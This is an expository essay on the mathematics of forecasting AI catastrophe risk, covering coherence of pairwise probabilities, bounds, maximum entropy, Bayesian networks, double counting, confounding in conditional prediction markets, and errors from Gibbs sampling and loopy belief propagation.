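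### Three events that fit only in pairs

Suppose a forecaster gives each of three companies a 50% chance of being the first to build some AI system. Only one company can be first, so every conditional probability in the matrix is zero. Each pair passes all three rules, because two companies can each have a 50% chance if one of them is certain to be first. But the three chances add up to 150%, so no joint distribution fits them. Dalkey's pair-by-pair check can't detect this inconsistency. *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory* (2024) uses an equivalent example to show that agreement between pairs doesn't guarantee that a joint distribution exists.

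In 1960 the mathematician Ernst Specker turned the puzzle into a story, which *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells. A seer sets his daughter's suitors a test with three closed boxes, each of which may hold a gem. Whichever two boxes a suitor opens, one is full and the other is empty. No fixed arrangement of gems could produce this result for every pair, because at least two of the three boxes must both be full or both be empty.

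Physicists study such cases because some quantum experiments produce results that are consistent for each set of measurements made together but fit no single joint distribution. Forecasts of future events should fit one, because each event will either happen or not happen in one shared history. *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities* (Szabó, 2007) explains the reasoning with an imaginary logbook that has one row per run of an experiment and records a 1 or a 0 for each event. Every row is a scenario, so frequencies counted from the logbook always fit a joint distribution.

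For three events, Szabó lists four conditions beyond the pairwise ones. One of them is:

P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) ≤ 1

The three companies break it, since the left side comes to 1.5.

Few people would give three rivals 50% each, but it is easy to make the same kind of mistake less obviously. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress, a serious incident and a strict treaty a 40% chance each. If an incident happens, the forecaster gives an 80% chance that progress was rapid and an 80% chance of a treaty. If progress is rapid, the forecaster gives a treaty only a 20% chance. Each judgement is plausible, and the probabilities for each pair of events are consistent. But the two 80% judgements imply that rapid progress and a treaty occur together in at least 60% of futures with an incident, which is 24% of all futures. The 20% judgement implies that they occur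 together in only 8% of all futures.

Such conflicts soon become too hard to spot by eye. *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (Abramsky, 2020) describes Itamar Pitowsky's result that deciding whether a set of individual and pairwise probabilities fits any joint distribution is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. Ten events involve 1,024 unknowns, one for each scenario, which ordinary software handles easily, but 40 events have far too many scenarios to list.

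There is one reliable way to avoid the problem. The mathematician Vorob'ev proved in 1962 that if the links between events don't form a loop, agreement between neighbouring pairs guarantees a joint distribution. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) illustrates this with a chain A–B–C, where the two pairs can be glued together at B:

P(A, B and C) = P(A and B) × P(B and C) / P(B)

Conversely, when the links form a loop, some sets of answers pass every pairwise check but fit no joint distribution, as *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) sets out.

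Ten events joined in a tree have nine links and no loops, while a full matrix has 45 links and many loops. The tree is much easier to keep coherent, but this is partly because the forecaster answers fewer questions. If the analyst never asks about the link between treaties and rapid progress, the contradiction won't appear in the numbers, but the forecaster will still hold all three beliefs.

### Coherent pairs that leave the route open

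The pairwise probabilities of three events can leave open the chance that all three happen. Suppose A is heads on one fair coin, B is heads on a second, and C is the event that the coins match. Each event has a 50% chance, and learning about any one of them doesn't change the chance of any other. All three happen when both coins land heads, which is 25% of the time. If C is instead the event that the coins differ, the pairwise probabilities are the same, but the three events can never all happen. If a third fair coin decides C, the pairwise probabilities are still the same, and the chance of all three is 12.5%.

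| Events that happen | C: coins match | C: third coin | C: coins differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Exactly two | 0% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Exactly one | 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |

The probability that all the events happen together can't exceed 25%, because each pair happens together only 25% of the time. Any figure from 0 to 25% fits the pairwise answers equally well.

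The relative uncertainty grows as the events become rarer. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and no two failures are correlated, multiplying the three rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that all fail together. But the pairwise probabilities allow any chance from zero to one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the multiplied figure. The upper limit is ten times the multiplied figure for safeguards that fail 10% of the time, and only double for the coins. Pairwise probabilities therefore constrain the chance of a catastrophe least, in relative terms, when it requires several unlikely failures.

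Even the small R, I, C matrix doesn't determine how the chance of catastrophe after an incident depends on the speed of progress. Its entries allow that chance to be anywhere from 7.3% to 11% with rapid progress, and from 6.7% to 19% without it. When one figure is at the top of its range, the other is at the bottom, so an incident could be more dangerous with rapid progress or without it. A government deciding whether to slow development after an incident would need to know which is true.

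### Reporting the range

An analyst with coherent but incomplete answers can report the whole range they allow, select one distribution from it, or add assumptions that narrow it. Another invented example shows how much this choice matters. A sudden jump in AI capability and a collapse of oversight are independent, and each has a 10% chance. The chance of catastrophe is 50% if both happen and 1% otherwise. A perfectly accurate expert who answers only pairwise questions would put catastrophe at 1.49% overall, and at 5.9% given either event, without specifying whether the other happens. The analyst wants to know the chance of catastrophe if both happen.

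Linear programming finds the largest and smallest values of the quantity of interest that the expert's answers allow. The unknowns are the eight scenario probabilities. None can be negative, they must sum to 1, and the probabilities of the scenarios that each answer covers must add up to that answer. Here the range is 0 to 59%.

The range requires no assumptions beyond the expert's answers, and the true 50% lies inside it. Jackson and Lawton suggested in 1976 that such bounds could replace the random simulations used in cross-impact analysis. For safety decisions, the upper bound may be enough. Salo and colleagues propose that a regulator could accept a system if the upper bound is below the tolerable risk, reject it if the lower bound is above that risk, and otherwise collect more information. With a range of 0 to 59%, the regulator would nearly always have to collect more information.

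Bounds are more useful when any one of several events is enough to cause the harm. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) considers four events with chances of 35%, 19%, 13% and 20%. Given only those figures, the chance that at least one happens could be as high as 87%. If the events are pairwise independent, the maximum falls to 68.8%, not far above the 63.4% that full independence gives. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that pairwise independence never lowers this maximum by more than a quarter. So an analyst who assumes full independence can't be far off about the chance that *any* of several dangers will occur, but can be wrong by a factor of 100 about the chance that *all* of them will.

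Salo and colleagues applied bounds to a model of a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. The model has nine factors, such as earthquakes and cracks in the concrete, which combine into 1,152 scenarios. The risk is the chance that people receive a radiation dose above a safety threshold.

| Information supplied | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| Ranges for the marginal probabilities | 57.6% |
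| Plus dependencies between linked factors | 57.1% |
| Plus near-independence of six factors | 42.7% |

In this illustration, the elicited dependencies narrowed the range only a little. Nearly all of the reduction came from stating which factors don't affect each other. The figures don't measure the safety of the real site.

### Choosing the most even distribution

Planners often want one number instead of a range. A common method is to choose the distribution with maximum entropy, −Σ p log p summed over all scenarios. Entropy is highest when every scenario is equally likely, so this rule picks the most even distribution that fits the answers. Given only marginals, it makes all the events independent. Given pairwise probabilities as well, it reproduces them but adds no separate three-way interaction. *Bounding Probabilities Of Causation* uses maximum entropy to select a causal model that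 fits the known marginals, and linear programming to find bounds.

The rule gives sensible results when there is no special three-way effect. For the coins it gives 12.5%, and for the R, I, C matrix it recovers the original 10% chance of catastrophe given rapid progress and an incident. But for the capability jump and the collapse of oversight it gives about 22%, less than half the true 50%.

Maximum entropy adds no pattern that the expert didn't report, which makes it a reasonable default for ordinary combinations of events but a poor one for catastrophes. Engineers try to design systems so that no single failure causes disaster, so the disasters that remain tend to come from combinations of failures. An analyst who assumes that nothing special happens when failures coincide leaves out much of what they set out to estimate.

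Software can also make this choice without anyone noticing. Roponen and Salo's solver starts from equal probabilities and ends close to an even distribution wherever the experts have said nothing. They acknowledge that another solver or starting point could give a different answer. SMIC instead made the leading scenario as likely as possible. Roponen and Salo suggest searching for other distributions that match the same expert answers, including the one that makes a chosen scenario most likely. If that scenario is the catastrophe, the search shows how much a reassuringly low probability depends on the software's default.

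### Assuming a structure

Defenders of Bayesian networks can reply that comparing 55 numbers with 1,023 exaggerates the problem, because most events affect an outcome only through a few others. If each of ten events has at most two parents, the whole joint distribution needs at most 35 numbers, fewer than a pairwise matrix. These numbers are also better chosen. If the network has arrows from both the capability jump and the collapse of oversight to catastrophe, the analyst must ask how likely catastrophe is when both occur, and the expert answers 50%.

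Sparse structure also makes the calculation practical. Roponen and Salo found that their workstations ran out of memory when fitting tens of thousands of scenarios at once. With conditional independence, a laptop solved the 177,147-scenario study in 3.9 seconds.

The drawback is that someone has to justify every missing arrow. Ten events have 45 possible arrows, and a network with at most two parents per event includes no more than 17. Leaving out each of the other 28 or more requires a claim such as that rapid progress affects catastrophe only through incidents. If the analyst leaves out the arrow from oversight to catastrophe, the network gives a 5.9% chance of catastrophe when both conditions hold, which is wrong by a factor of more than eight.

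Such claims can enter a model with little scrutiny. The experts in the 3D-printing study scored only the pairs they thought were significantly informative about each other, and the method treated the rest as conditionally independent. An expert might skip a pair because the events are unrelated or because the relationship is hard to judge, but only the first reason justifies leaving out an arrow.

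Analysts can test a missing arrow by asking the forecaster for a probability that isn't needed to build the network. The chain R → I → C implies a 5.5% chance of catastrophe given rapid progress. If the forecaster, asked directly, says 8%, either that answer or the chain is wrong. Asking one such question for each of 28 missing arrows would bring the total to 63 questions, which is demanding but feasible. In a complementary test from Salo and colleagues, analysts replace exact independence with a narrow range of multipliers, from 0.995 to 1.005 in the Dessel model, and see how far the result moves.

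Pairwise tests can still miss an event's dependence on a combination of other events. In the two-coin example, neither A nor B alone changes the probability of C, that the coins match, so an analyst who tested one arrow at a time would draw none. Yet the two tosses together determine whether C happens. To find a dependence like that, the analyst has to suspect the combination and ask about it directly.

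## Double counting and the difference between evidence and cause

A pairwise conditional measures the whole association between two events, including any part that runs through other events. In the R, I, C example, rapid progress raises the chance of catastrophe only through incidents. An analyst who has only the pairwise figures can easily count that influence twice. The figures can also mislead a government that treats an association as an effect when choosing its policy.

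### Multiplying relative risks

Suppose rapid progress and a serious incident have both happened, and the analyst wants the chance of catastrophe. A tempting shortcut uses relative risks, another name for the cross-impact multipliers P(C|R)/P(C) and P(C|I)/P(C):

- Rapid progress: 5.5% / 3.34% = 1.65
- An incident: 10% / 3.34% = 2.99

Multiplying the starting probability by both factors gives 3.34% × 1.65 × 2.99 = 16.5%, but the correct figure is 10%. Rapid progress raises the risk only by making an incident more likely, so it adds no further risk once an incident has happened. Including the 1.65 therefore overstates the risk by that factor.

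Bayes' rule shows when the shortcut would work:

P(C|R and I) = P(C) × P(R and I|C) / P(R and I)

The shortcut replaces the final fraction with P(R|C)/P(R) × P(I|C)/P(I). This is correct only if R and I are as strongly associated in futures with a catastrophe as they are across all futures. Across all futures in the example, R and I occur together 1.92 times as often as they would if they were independent, but among futures with a catastrophe the ratio is only 1.17.

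Multiplying the factors together can also produce a probability above 100%. For example, two signs that each triple a 20% risk would raise it to 180%. A conditional tree avoids this problem by multiplying the risk by 1.82, rather than 2.99, when an incident follows rapid progress.

### Common causes, overlapping events and shared arguments

Forecasters can double count two indicators even if neither causes the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a leading AI company has weak safety controls. The chance of catastrophe is 10% with weak controls and 1% with sound ones, or 2.8% overall. A failed outside audit and a wave of resignations by safety staff are each 80% likely if the controls are weak and 10% likely if they are sound, and neither affects the other.

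Either sign alone raises the chance of catastrophe to 7%, a relative risk of 2.5. Multiplying by 2.5 twice gives 17.5%, but the correct figure after both signs is 9.5%. A third sign of the same kind would raise the multiplied figure to 44%. The correct figure can never exceed 10%, however many signs appear, because the signs are evidence only about the state of the controls.

The remedy is to add the common cause to the network. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) gives an example from a network for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. A plant expert first treated cold damage in an orchard and reports of cold damage in the region as separate results of a harsh winter. The expert later decided that the two were still related even when the winter's weather was known. Both depended on whether the region's trees had actually suffered cold damage, which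 nobody could observe directly. Adding that event to the network fixed the problem, but the expert first had to notice the remaining connection.

Overlapping definitions cause a simpler kind of double counting. Suppose AI has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and biology a 2% chance, and both figures include the same 1% chance of a pandemic made with AI. The chance of at least one such catastrophe is 4%, not the 5% obtained by adding the two figures. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible AI harms, has many overlapping entries, so adding up the risks of all its entries would count some disasters several times.

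Several estimates can also rest on a single argument. Suppose a forecaster at 5% hears three experts each say 10%, and treats each as a separate reason to roughly double the odds. The forecast rises to 33%. If all three experts got their figure from the same essay, the forecaster has heard one argument three times and should stop at about 10%, even if the essay is convincing. The same double counting can occur in one person's answers, when a belief that AI systems will seek power raises the estimate for every branch of a tree.

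### Chains that make the risk too small

Ignoring dependence can also make a risk look too small. Multiplying the three marginal probabilities in the R, I, C example, 40% × 26% × 3.34%, gives a 0.35% chance that all three events happen. The correct figure is 2%, almost six times as high, because each event makes the next more likely.

Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that modellers rarely justify this assumption. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware evade detection. If two steps of an attack each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 9% if they are independent, but it could be as high as 30% if the same systems succeed at both. Modelling the dependence doesn't always improve the estimate, because it can add parameters that are more uncertain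 than the ones they were meant to correct.

Forecasters disagree about how often this happens in practice. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* estimates the probability of AI that would transform the economy by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps towards it. A reader objected that some steps, such as lower running costs and much greater production of chips, tend to happen together, so the joint probability should be higher than the product. The forecasters replied that their 46% for chip production already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that their unconditional figure would have been much lower.

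If the figures really are conditional, the multiplication is exact:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Those figures are hard to supply. A forecaster might think AI progress is equally likely to be easy, with an 80% chance of success at each of five steps, or hard, with a 20% chance at each. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five chances gives 3%. But each success is evidence that progress is easy, so the conditional chances should be 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%, which multiply to 16%. A forecaster who raises the later chances only slightly, say to 55%, will still get an answer that is much too low. To estimate the fifth step properly, forecasters have to imagine that their doubts about the first four were wrong and ask what else that would change.

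Even a chain of perfectly conditioned forecasts covers only one route to catastrophe. In the R, I, C example, the chain from rapid progress through an incident to catastrophe has a 2% probability, but the total probability of catastrophe is 3.34%. Reporting the chain's probability as the overall risk would understate that risk by 40%.

### Asking about combinations

The most direct remedy is to ask for the probability of catastrophe given both events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a separate survey on combinations of questions as part of its conditional-tree study. This approach doesn't need a formula to combine the answers, but the answers are useful only if people can picture the combination, and the number of questions doubles with each added event.

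The noisy-OR rule needs far fewer answers. It assumes that each cause, when present, gets an independent chance to produce the effect, so the effect fails to happen only if every cause fails. With a base rate p₀ for causes outside the model, and pᵢ for the probability of the effect when cause i is the only listed cause present, the rule is:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × the product of (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p₀) over the causes present

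Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% with neither an AI-assisted cyberattack nor an AI-designed pathogen, 5% with only the attack and 8% with only the pathogen. The background causes fail 99% of the time. The 5% already includes them, so the attack itself fails with probability 0.95/0.99, and the pathogen with probability 0.92/0.99. If both happen:

P(C) = 1 − 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) × (0.92/0.99) = 11.7%

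Multiplying the fivefold and eightfold increases would give 40%.

The noisy-OR rule needs 11 numbers for ten causes, compared with 1,024 for every combination. Henrion tested it against an expert's answers about what makes apple trees grow late in the season. The expert put the chance of late growth at 10% normally, 60% after a warm autumn, 80% after late pruning and 90% after both. The rule gave 91% for both. For a symptom with three possible causes, the rule cut 18 numbers to five, though its results differed from the expert's answers by up to 15 percentage points. These comparisons test only whether the rule reproduces the expert's beliefs, which could be wrong.

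The rule's result depends on how the questions are worded. In the R, I, C example, the chance of catastrophe with rapid progress but no incident is 1%, the same as the base rate, and the rule correctly gives 10% when both happen. If the analyst uses the pairwise 5.5% instead, the rule double counts again and gives 14.1%.

Because noisy-OR assumes independent chances, it also cannot represent causes that are dangerous mainly in combination. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* argues that causes seldom act this independently in the networks it considers. In the earlier example, an extreme case, a capability jump or a collapse of oversight alone leaves the chance of catastrophe at 1%, but both together raise it to 50%. Noisy-OR would give 1% for both together. It suits separate routes to disaster much better than safeguards that back each other up.

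The noisy-OR rule also doesn't apply to warning signs. *Parameter Adjustment in Bayes Networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate* (2013) explains that each link in the rule means that one event produces another, which is a stronger claim than statistical association. A failed audit doesn't produce a catastrophe, so it shouldn't be assigned a separate probability of causing one.

### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

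People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight uses this figure in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* to illustrate confounding, in which a common cause creates an association that is easy to mistake for a causal effect. People with high levels also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

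P(C|do(I)) is the probability of C if someone intervenes to make I happen, whereas P(C|I) is the probability of C if someone merely learns that I has happened. If the arrows in the chain R → I → C represent causes, preventing all incidents would lower the chance of catastrophe from 3.34% to 1%. If weak safety controls caused both incidents and catastrophes, and incidents did not themselves cause catastrophes, the forecaster could give the same conditional probabilities, but preventing the incidents would leave the risk at 3.34%.

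Confounding can even make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI becomes obviously dangerous, and that governments are more likely to sign a safety treaty if it does. The treaty halves the risk in both cases:

| | Danger obvious | Danger not obvious |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe without a treaty | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe with a treaty | 10% | 0.5% |

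A perfectly accurate forecaster would put the chance of catastrophe at 7.9% given a treaty and 2.7% given no treaty. A government that mistook the difference for the treaty's effect would reject the treaty. The treaty looks harmful because the danger is obvious in 77% of the futures that include one.

To find the effect, the analyst has to keep the chance of obvious danger at 30% in both cases:

- With a treaty imposed: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 3.35%
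- With a treaty ruled out: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%

This correction works only if obvious danger is the sole common cause. If treaties also depend on how well governments cooperate, and cooperation reduces the risk in other ways, the analyst has to account for cooperation too.

### The argument over conditional markets

Prediction markets face the same problem. In a conditional market, traders bet on an outcome and get their money back if a condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, in which a government adopts whichever policy traders in these markets associate with better results.

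*Prediction Markets are Confounded* objected in 2015 that prices in conditional prediction markets don't estimate effects. Dynomight gives the example of a market on nuclear war, conditional on the US president ordering a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would combine traders' views of the danger of combat with Russia and of what the order would reveal about the president's willingness to take other risks.

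The problem can remain even when the market makes the decision. In another of Dynomight's examples, coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips the one with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. If traders learn which side B always lands on before the market closes, the organiser will flip B only if that side is heads. A bet on B therefore either wins or is refunded, so it is worth nearly $1, even though flipping B regardless would produce heads only 59% of the time.

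*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that a user of the forecasting site Manifold set up this market, and that the price of coin B rose to 90%. The post accepts the result but calls the case artificial, partly because real decisions rarely come with exact odds and a scheduled revelation.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when decision-makers use information that the prices don't reflect. His proposed remedies are to let officials trade on what they know, announce when the decision will come, or let the market decide. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he agrees that the coin prices are badly biased, but attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price and before someone decides. If the right time to decide is uncertain, Hanson would hold a new market at each possible decision time,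 with waiting as one of the options.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that a market's own decision can reveal information. For example, traders might believe that the market would approve a wasteful project, such as a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, only when the economy is strong. Approval would then be a sign of good times, and the bull could win even though it does slight harm. A useful bailout could lose for the opposite reason, much like the treaty. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The post's main real-world case is a set of markets at Ford in the mid-2000s, where traders were too optimistic about many proposed car features. Ford may have cancelled some of those bets instead of settling them, which makes the results hard to interpret.

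Both sides accept that random decisions can separate effects from associations, as in medical trials. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a result by Chen and colleagues that a partly random decision rule can reward honest forecasts, whereas always choosing the option that looks best may not. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the idea to choosing which scientific studies to repeat. If a study has a 5% chance of being selected, the organisers multiply the payouts on it by 20, so traders have reason to forecast every study carefully.

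The dispute is over the cost of making some decisions at random. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes cancelling the bets 99.9% of the time and making a random decision in the remaining 0.1%. The government could then use the prices in nearly every case, but traders would need stakes about a thousand times larger to make their effort worthwhile. The critique of futarchy adds that a rich company could push up the price of its preferred policy at little risk, because its bets would almost never count. Defenders answer that larger subsidies would attract other traders to bet against it.

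For AI catastrophe, Dynomight's objection seems stronger than Hanson's remedies. Governments would often decide using secret intelligence that traders lack, which is the situation Hanson warns against. Choosing at random does no harm when the choice is which study to repeat, but few people would accept even a 0.1% chance of releasing a dangerous AI system by lottery. A market on human extinction also can't pay anyone who correctly bets that it will happen. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically.

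### Early warning and policy

A map of associations is enough for early warning. The failed audit and the resignations raise the estimated chance of catastrophe from 2.8% to 9.5%, which could justify an urgent inspection even though neither event does any damage. The warning works as long as the association holds. If the company learns that resignations trigger inspections, it might pay unhappy staff to stay, and a lack of resignations would no longer be reassuring.

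Choosing a policy requires a causal map. Paying staff to stay would leave the risk at 2.8%, while ensuring the controls are sound would reduce it to 1%. A forecaster couldn't infer this difference from the association between resignations and catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues recommend separate models for judging whether a risk has crossed a threshold and for comparing ways of reducing it.

Forecasters can answer causal questions if the wording is clear: "If governments imposed this treaty regardless of how dangerous AI looked, how likely would a catastrophe be?" But accurate conditional forecasts can't confirm the answer. A 7.9% chance of catastrophe given a treaty is consistent with the treaty reducing the risk, increasing it or making no difference.

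## Errors added by approximate calculation

An analyst has to calculate the chance of catastrophe from the forecaster's answers. This takes a few lines of arithmetic for three events, but analysts often use approximations for larger networks. An approximation can give a wrong result even when the forecasts are good, and it can also turn contradictory forecasts into a figure that looks sound.

### The cost of an exact answer

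The simplest exact method is enumeration. The analyst lists every combination of events, multiplies conditional probabilities to get the probability of each one, and adds up the probabilities of those that include a catastrophe, as in the eight-row table for R, I and C. Each extra yes-or-no event doubles the number of rows.

| Events | Combinations | Memory at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 kilobytes |
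| 20 | about 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 9 gigabytes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 9 terabytes |

A laptop can process a million combinations in seconds, so exact calculation is practical for many networks of AI risk. It can also be practical for bigger networks if they have few arrows. In the chain R → I → C, the analyst uses R to calculate the chance of an incident and can then drop R from the calculation. In a dense network, removing an event leaves a table that covers every combination of the events linked to it, and 30 linked events would leave a billion rows. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999) note in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* that no known method, exact or approximate, is fast for every network. Prediction markets that take bets on combinations of events face the same problem.

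Language models make it easy to build networks too large to enumerate. *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026) describes a hackathon project in which a model read a US biodefence report and wrote out chains of events leading to harm. Other models then merged near-duplicate events and estimated the probabilities. The network has far more than 20 events, so Marx simulated it, drawing each event at random after its causes. Marx presents the project as a proof of concept and advises against basing decisions on its estimates.

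The simulation is reasonable, but its inputs are crude. For each event, the model gives one probability that applies if *any* of its causes has happened, so two causes make the event no more likely than one does. Even a billion simulated runs would only calculate the results of that assumption more precisely, not make it more realistic.

Exact arithmetic can't make up for missing inputs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a network to estimate the overall chance that a cyberattack succeeds, but warns that the network has too few parameters to answer other questions, such as how likely one step of the attack is to succeed if another does. Enumerating every combination of outcomes would still produce a number for that question, but it would come from the network's simplifications rather than from anything an expert had said.

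### Gibbs sampling from conflicting answers

Gibbs sampling approximates the probabilities of scenarios in a network where each event has a probability given the state of all the others. The program starts from any scenario, such as one in which no event happens. It picks an event, looks up its probability given the current state of the others, and uses that probability to redraw at random whether the event happens. After many thousands of redraws, the share of time spent in each scenario estimates that scenario's probability. If all the conditional probabilities come from one joint distribution and none of them is 0 or 1, the estimates approach that distribution.

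The program also settles down when no joint distribution exists. Suppose A is the theft of a powerful AI model and B is a major AI-assisted cyberattack. An expert gives four answers:

- P(A|B) = 0.8 and P(A|not B) = 0.2
- P(B|A) = 0.5 and P(B|not A) = 0.2

The answers are incoherent together, although each is plausible alone. The odds of a theft are 4 with an attack and 0.25 without one, a ratio of 16. The odds of an attack are 1 with a theft and 0.25 without one, a ratio of 4. These two odds ratios must be equal in any joint distribution.

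If the program updates A and B in turn, the probabilities settle where

P(A) = 0.2 + 0.6 × P(B) and P(B) = 0.2 + 0.3 × P(A)

The solution is 39.0% for a theft and 31.7% for an attack. But the chance of both depends on which event the program has just updated:

| | Just after updating B | Just after updating A | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 39.0% | 39.0% | – |
| P(B) | 31.7% | 31.7% | – |
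| P(A and B) | 19.5% | 25.4% | – |
| P(A given B) | 61.5% | 80% | 80% |
| P(B given A) | 50% | 65% | 50% |

Each update makes the results match the expert's answers about one event but stop matching the answers about the other. If the program picks the event to update at random, the chance that both events happen settles at 22.4%, and the results match neither the 80% nor the 50%. More redraws would make the results more precise but would not remove this mismatch.

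The error in the inputs could also be several times as large as the gap between update orders (19.5% versus 25.4%). If the expert's only mistake was the 50%, which should have been 80%, the answers become coherent and the chance of both is 40%. If the only mistake was the 80%, which should have been 50%, the chance of both is 14%.

Statisticians call such answers incompatible. *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors* (2022) credits Arnold and Press (1989) with pointing out that two sets of conditional probabilities may not fit any joint distribution, and describes the sampler's result as a compromise between the two sets. A later theorem by Arnold and colleagues, restated in *Multiple imputation for an incomplete covariate that is a ratio*, gives a general test for whether a joint distribution exists. For two yes-or-no events, this test reduces to comparing the odds ratios.

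The sampler's compromise is only one of several. In *Gibbs ensembles for nearly compatible and incompatible conditional models*, Chen, Ip and Wang use Gibbs sampling to search for the joint distribution that departs least from the stated conditionals. On simulated data, their results were closer to those conditionals than the results of earlier methods. Their method therefore summarizes an expert's answers better, but this isn't evidence that the answers are right.

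Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, apply Gibbs sampling to conditional probabilities from language models. In one test, they asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for random whole numbers from 0 to 99, which should all be equally common. Gibbs sampling brought the numbers much closer to an even spread than separate requests did. A version of the model trained to follow instructions had a bias of its own, which also affected the Gibbs results. Resampling can reduce errors that come from the order of the questions, but it cannot remove a bias shared by all the answers.

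### Why dependency networks can tolerate conflict

Some researchers use conflicting conditionals on purpose. In *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization* (2000), Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues introduced networks in which a program learns to predict each variable from the others separately, without checking that the predictions are consistent. This takes much less computation than learning a whole joint distribution. They used the networks to predict which television programmes people would watch and web pages they would visit, and found them almost as accurate as Bayesian networks. Conflicts between the learned conditionals do no harm in that task because a recommendation needs only one of them.

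Conflicts matter when someone needs a joint probability. In the longer journal version, Heckerman and colleagues call it "disturbing" that the result depends on the update order and contradicts many of the sampler's inputs. Their example is a network in which one variable depends on another, but not the other way round.

Experts could easily give answers of this kind. Suppose an expert believes that a serious AI incident raises the chance of strict regulation from 20% to 60%. When asked how likely an incident is given strict regulation, the expert reasons that a later law can't cause an earlier incident and gives the baseline 26%. By Bayes' rule, the answer should be 51%. The chance of both events is 15.6% just after the program updates regulation, but 7.9% just after it updates the incident, because that update makes the two events independent. A Bayesian network with an arrow from incident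 to regulation would not require the expert to answer the second question.

Heckerman and colleagues accept the risk because their conditionals all come from the same data. In the journal version's section *General Dependency Networks*, they argue that serious conflicts should be rare when the data set is large. In the study of preferences, the networks learned from the behaviour of 1,637 to 32,711 people. A forecaster thinking about AI catastrophe has no comparable record to keep the answers consistent. Heckerman and colleagues also considered dependency networks hard to elicit from experts, because the links have no causal meaning.

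More recent theory supports using these networks when the data is good. Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, prove that if the program updates events in random order, the error in the result can't exceed the average error in the conditionals, on a measure that compares conditional probabilities. They checked this on networks of 12 yes-or-no variables, small enough to calculate exactly. For one network, the mismatch between the result and the data fell from 0.15 to 0.007 when the training samples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

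That guarantee is weakest for rare events. The average weights each situation by its probability, so a network can score well overall and still be badly wrong about what follows a 1-in-1,000 warning sign. Takabatake and Akaho also caution that the sampler produces a separate distribution for each "what if" question. In the theft example, fixing B as true returns 80% for A, and fixing A as true returns 50% for B, which are the expert's original, contradictory answers.

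Small mistakes in the inputs can also have large effects on the result. Suppose two events each have a 99% chance if the other happens and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. These answers are coherent and imply that each event has a 9.1% chance overall. If the 0.1% were really 0.2%, the overall chance would be 16.7%. Approximation doesn't cause this change, since the exact calculation gives the same figures. *Near Consistency*, another section of the journal version, cites a mathematical limit on this kind of amplification, but in the section's worked example that limit is a relative error of 1,680%, far more than the error that occurred. An analyst would do better to ask for the overall probabilities directly and compare them with the calculated ones.

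### Loopy belief propagation

Belief propagation avoids random draws. Each event sends its neighbours a message that summarises what the rest of the network implies about it, and each neighbour combines the messages it receives and passes on the result. This gives exact answers after a few rounds if the network has no loops, even when the direction of the arrows is ignored. "Loopy" belief propagation applies the same procedure to a network that has loops, where evidence can travel round a loop and return to the event it came from as if it were new.

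In a model of three events linked in a triangle, X, Y and Z each have a 50% chance. The model triples the weight of a scenario for every pair of events that agree, meaning that both happen or neither does. Any two events then agree 83% of the time. A report makes X twice as likely to have happened as not, so X's probability should be 67%. But the report also raises the probability of Y, which raises that of Z, which raises that of X again, and the same happens in the other direction. The messages settle with X at 71%. If agreement multiplies the weight by nine instead of three, they settle with X at 87%, although the correct answer is still 67%.

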